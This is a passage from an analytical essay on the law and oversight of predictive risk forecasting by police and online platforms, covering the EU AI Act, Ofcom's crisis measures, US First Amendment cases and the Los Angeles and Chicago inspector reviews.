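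The ban covers risk assessments of natural persons, so most of the forecasts discussed here, including those about viral stories, fall outside it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, predictions about places are generally excluded too, which would exempt burglary maps like those in Plainfield. But if police use the map to give individual residents a higher risk score, the system may count as assessing those people.

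The same reasoning probably applies to groups. A forecast that a protest group has a 10% chance of turning violent doesn't assess any one member. If the software gives each member a risk score for offending because they belong to the group, it starts to resemble the banned practice. A supplier could still argue that the score doesn't rest solely on profiling, for example if a member has posted a specific threat.

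The act does mention groups in its list of high-risk systems, which includes police tools that assess the personality traits or past criminal behaviour of "natural persons or groups". High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, automatic logging and human oversight. A tool that scores protest groups by their members' criminal records might qualify as high-risk, but one that only counts shares per hour probably wouldn't. The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, so a government might try to classify protest monitoring as national security.

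### Britain's crisis rules

Britain has gone further than the EU in setting out what platforms should do about a possible surge of disorder. In June 2025, a year after riots followed the murder of three girls in Southport, the communications regulator Ofcom proposed that platforms prepare for spikes in illegal content during a crisis and stop recommending possibly illegal material until someone had reviewed it. Ofcom planned to add both measures to the codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. Platforms may choose other methods, but those that follow the codes count as complying with the duties the codes cover.

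Ofcom hurried the crisis measures because the government, Parliament and others were strongly interested in them, according to a UK government memorandum. The law firm Reed Smith's record of the act's progress, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, gives 2 November 2026 as the date they came into force. They apply to large platforms with at least a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or threats, and to platforms of any size with a high risk of such harms.

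Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the public in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to result from, or lead to, a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content. A local emergency can qualify. Misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children under the Online Safety Act doesn't count, although several organisations asked Ofcom to include it.

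A platform should activate its plan when it decides that a crisis is occurring or likely to occur, so a forecast can trigger the plan. Each platform chooses its own warning signs, such as news reports, information from police or a rise in complaints. It then deploys a crisis team, which might add moderators, search for keywords or have staff look through viral posts. Large platforms also open a direct channel for police to contact them.

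Platforms will therefore keep some of the record that accountability requires. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if sooner, the platform should write down its key decisions and assess whether the plan is still adequate. Ofcom suggests a fuller log with the reasons for each decision and a check on accuracy, but leaves the choice to the platform. The platform doesn't have to publish the analysis or send it to Ofcom, though Ofcom can ask for it. The platform can also keep the plan secret, and Ofcom's list of what the plan should contain doesn't mention telling users about temporary measures.

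The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Ofcom accepted that moderation errors might increase when platforms have to balance speed against accuracy, but still judged the measures proportionate. That judgment may be right. Ofcom's case for the benefits is that prepared teams lose less time and communicate better, which is plausible but doesn't show how much violence the measures prevent. If platforms keep their analyses private, the next version of the rules may rest on the same reasoning.

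The codes are more demanding where software detects known material. According to Reed Smith, the rules for matching uploads against a database of intimate images shared without consent cover false positives, human review and regular checks of the software's effectiveness. Ofcom's *Annual report on notices to deal with terrorism and/or CSEA content* describes its power to require technology against terrorism and child abuse content, and the act provides for minimum standards of accuracy for that technology. Under the crisis measures, platforms should keep their warning signs under review, but there is no standard for how often these may be wrong.

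The proposal on recommendations took longer, and the government laid further changes to the codes before Parliament on 16 November 2026. According to the minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), these changes will keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while platforms assess it. The 2025 proposal had referred to users in general. Parliament has 40 days to object, so the measure was not yet in force in early December.

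It is easier to hold someone to account for a mistake under this measure than for a mistaken crisis forecast, because a reviewer can decide whether a post is illegal by reading it. The main risk is that a lawful post waits too long for review. The package also contains a new code on proactive technologies, which covers "unknown content" according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Murray says Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against more kinds of harm.

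British users can complain if proactive technology makes their posts less visible, but they have to argue that the platform used it in a way its terms didn't allow. Again, the complaint doesn't address whether the forecast was right. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, criticizes the act more broadly, arguing that it has to be clear and precise enough for users as well as platforms to foresee its effects, because users' freedom of expression is at stake when a platform acts to comply. An unpublished crisis plan whose warning signs the platform chose itself is hard to reconcile with that principle.

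### American law and the choice of censor

In the United States, the most important legal question is who intervenes, because the First Amendment restricts governments. Its limits are especially strict for prior restraints, which are official orders that stop speech before it happens. The Supreme Court applies a heavy presumption against them.

*Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968) concerned a forecast much like those discussed here. A white supremacist party had held an aggressive rally in a Maryland town and planned another for the next day. Local officials feared violence and persuaded a judge to ban the party's rallies for ten days. The Supreme Court overturned the order because the officials had made no effort to tell the party about the hearing. It reasoned that a judge who hears only one side can't reliably assess the facts or keep the order narrow.

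Under the incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a government may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A risk score estimates only the likelihood, not what the speaker intended, and a forecast for next month isn't about imminent action. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected a demonstrator who had said the crowd would take the street later, partly because he had named no particular time.

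In *Collins v. Jordan* (1996), a federal appeals court held that officials may not ban a protest simply because earlier ones had led to violence. The case concerned protests in San Francisco in 1992, after a jury acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King. After looting and violence on the first night, the city banned gatherings and arrested demonstrators. The usual remedy is to punish those who break the law. Cities may still send more police and set neutral rules on the time and place of a march.

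Private platforms face none of these limits. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed are generally protected expression. Section 230, a federal law, also shields platforms from most lawsuits over moderation. In the United States, the imaginary platform could therefore limit all 499 harmless groups and usually owe them no explanation. Texas and Florida passed laws requiring large platforms to explain some of their decisions, but the Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts without deciding whether those requirements are constitutional.

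A government might try to avoid limits on its own power by pressing a platform to act for it. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a challenge to federal contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had probably caused the restrictions on their posts or would cause future ones. Users can't trace a decision to a government warning if neither the government nor the platform has to disclose the warning.

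### What inspectors found in Los Angeles and Chicago

Two American police forces had independent inspectors with access to internal records, so their experience shows what oversight can achieve.

The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission, Mark Smith, reported on the police department's data-driven programmes in March 2019, after campaigners demanded an investigation. One programme, LASER, kept a list of "chronic offenders". The programme gave people five points for each of several facts, such as gang membership or an arrest with a handgun, and one point for each recent police contact. Officers received bulletins about the people with the highest scores. A stop could therefore raise the score that justified the next stop, much like the feedback loop in the urn model.

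Smith found that police divisions had chosen people for the list inconsistently. More than four in ten of those listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The department also used PredPol, but its results were hard to interpret because of problems with the records of how long officers had spent in the predicted areas. The review couldn't establish how much crime either programme had prevented.

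The department had already suspended the list in August 2018, during the review. It ended LASER in April 2019 and dropped PredPol a year later. The police chief, Michel Moore, cited the pandemic's budget pressures as the reason for dropping PredPol, so the review's part in that decision is uncertain.

Chicago police used risk scores for people rather than places. The Strategic Subject List and a later model estimated who was likely to be involved in a shooting, as a victim or attacker. In January 2020 the city's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, said that the scores were unreliable, training for officers was poor, and control over who could see the scores inside and outside the department was weak. The models also drew on arrests that hadn't led to convictions, so someone cleared by a court could still face closer attention because of the arrest.

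The Chicago police stopped using the models in November 2019, two months before the report appeared. The best evidence on the models' effects came from a 2016 study of an early version of the list by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute. It found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Both reviews gave the public information it couldn't have obtained otherwise, and the Los Angeles review probably hastened the end of LASER. But they came late, since LASER had begun in 2011 and Chicago's list in about 2012. Neither review produced a false-alarm rate, because the departments hadn't kept the records or made the comparisons needed to calculate one. An inspector can find inconsistent selection by reading files, but can't make the missing comparisons afterward.

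### The case for prohibition

Repeated failures of this kind lead some critics to conclude that better oversight won't solve the problem. La Quadrature du Net's *La police prédictive en France* (2024) calls for a ban on police software that forecasts where crime will occur. The group argues that such systems have little or no effect on crime, direct more police towards people who already face discrimination, and encourage officers to exceed their legal powers. It adds that nobody has properly evaluated the systems and that the bodies responsible for supervising them have failed in that duty.

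The group's own investigation supports the complaint about secrecy. In spring 2022 the group sent several rounds of requests for impact studies, internal documentation and source code to the Interior Ministry, local authorities and the CNIL, France's data-protection regulator. Too few of the requests succeeded. The company Edicia claimed on its website to have sold its Smart Police software to more than 350 municipal forces.

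The proposed ban fits the Plainfield case well, because police there would have lost almost nothing by giving up software that was nearly always wrong. It fits other cases less well, because much forecasting doesn't depend on AI. The FBI's warning before the *New York Post* story came from people, and so did the police estimate of the French turnout on 17 October. Under a ban, officers could still act on hunches, which leave even less for an auditor to examine. La Quadrature du Net could reply that a hunch affects one patrol, while software can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of towns.

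Wang and colleagues make a more general argument about "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They compiled 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection. They identify seven flaws that better engineering can't easily fix, and argue that any such system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them.

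One flaw of these systems is the lack of a way to contest their decisions. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud contributed to false accusations against about 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to challenge them. The government eventually resigned. Wang and colleagues add that a proper appeal process would use up much of the staff time that such systems are supposed to save.

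At ten minutes each, the imaginary platform's 517 flags would take about 86 hours a month to review. If a person with local knowledge spent two hours hearing each group's side, the work would take more than 1,000 hours a month. A global platform could afford the six or seven extra staff needed. A small town's police force probably couldn't, and might do better to spend the money on ordinary officers.

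The argument concerns predictions about individuals, so it doesn't automatically apply to movements or stories, but most of the flaws it identifies carry over. Interventions change the outcome, developers use rule violations as a proxy for violence, models are used in conditions unlike their training data, and organisers learn to avoid detection. The argument places the burden of proof on the developer, and a system that met that burden would be legitimate. WhatsApp's limit on repeated forwarding might meet it, since the limit applies to everyone and makes no prediction about any person, but a secret score for protest groups would be much less likely to.

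### Use under conditions

Others would allow early intervention if the organisation published its thresholds and error rates, kept some cases as a holdout, and let outsiders check the results. The case for outside checks is strong. Wang and colleagues describe a tool made by Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but after hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool, an independent study found 0.63. Epic then stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Doctors can confirm whether a patient had sepsis, so testing a sepsis tool is far easier than testing one that predicts unrest.

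The common objection that openness helps violent groups evade detection is true of the words or patterns that raise a score, so these may have to stay confidential. But an organiser learns little from hearing that the platform acts at a risk of 3%, because they can't see their own score. Without naming anyone, the platform could also publish the number of groups it limited, how long the limits lasted, and the rate of harm in the holdout.

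These conditions suit a large platform that slows individual posts, because it has millions of cases, the action is mild, and it can measure the effect within weeks. Small services would struggle to meet them, and Smith cites a government estimate that 80% of the 25,000 British providers covered by the Online Safety Act have fewer than ten employees. A volunteer-run forum with a high risk of hate falls under Ofcom's crisis measures, but it will never have enough cases for a holdout. It could still keep a dated log and tell users afterwards what it did.

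The conditions also fail for Facebook's action against the Patriot Party, because it was a single movement with nothing to compare it to. Published thresholds would have let outsiders argue about whether the evidence was strong enough, but no audit could have established whether the party would have grown if Facebook hadn't acted. Supporters of conditional use therefore have to say what should happen when a condition can't be met. If the organisation may go ahead anyway, the conditions protect people only in the cases where mistakes are easiest to find.

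### The case against strict duties

Opponents of strict duties argue that they would allow violence that could have been prevented. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) says that online content fuelled the riots after the Southport murders, and that ordinary moderation may not be enough in such exceptional events. The first riot began the day after the murders. The simulations of Twitter showed that speed matters for viral stories too. A platform that had to prove an intervention was justified before acting would usually act too late.

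Stop the Steal offers some support for this view. The movement kept re-forming while Facebook judged each group separately, and a law that demanded individual proof for every group would make that failure permanent. But Facebook missed the danger even though American law didn't require it to notify the groups, hear their appeals or run a holdout, so freedom from such duties doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

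The argument is much stronger against some duties than others. Requiring a judge's approval first could let a riot go ahead, and a holdout could leave a dangerous group alone. But storing a score and a reason takes seconds, and notice and publication can wait until the danger has passed. These duties may still make staff more cautious, because a written reason can embarrass them later. That caution will sometimes cause them to miss a real danger, but it will also discourage careless labels like the one police in Georgia attached to opponents of a training centre.

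Lawmakers could let a platform or police force act at once but make the restriction end after, say, 48 hours unless an independent reviewer confirms it. This would have allowed a fast response in Southport. It wouldn't help a wrongly restricted campaign whose vote takes place on the second day, so a short deadline needs an exception for events that can't be repeated.

French law already lets the organisers of a banned march ask an administrative judge for an urgent ruling, normally given within 48 hours. The judge can suspend the ban if it is clearly unlawful. The judge has to decide whether the evidence of danger justifies a ban and whether a milder measure would be enough, but not whether the forecast will come true. The procedure works only if people hear about the ban in time. In spring 2023 the Paris police were publishing bans so late that marchers had little chance to challenge them,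 and in April a court ordered the police prefect to publish them earlier.
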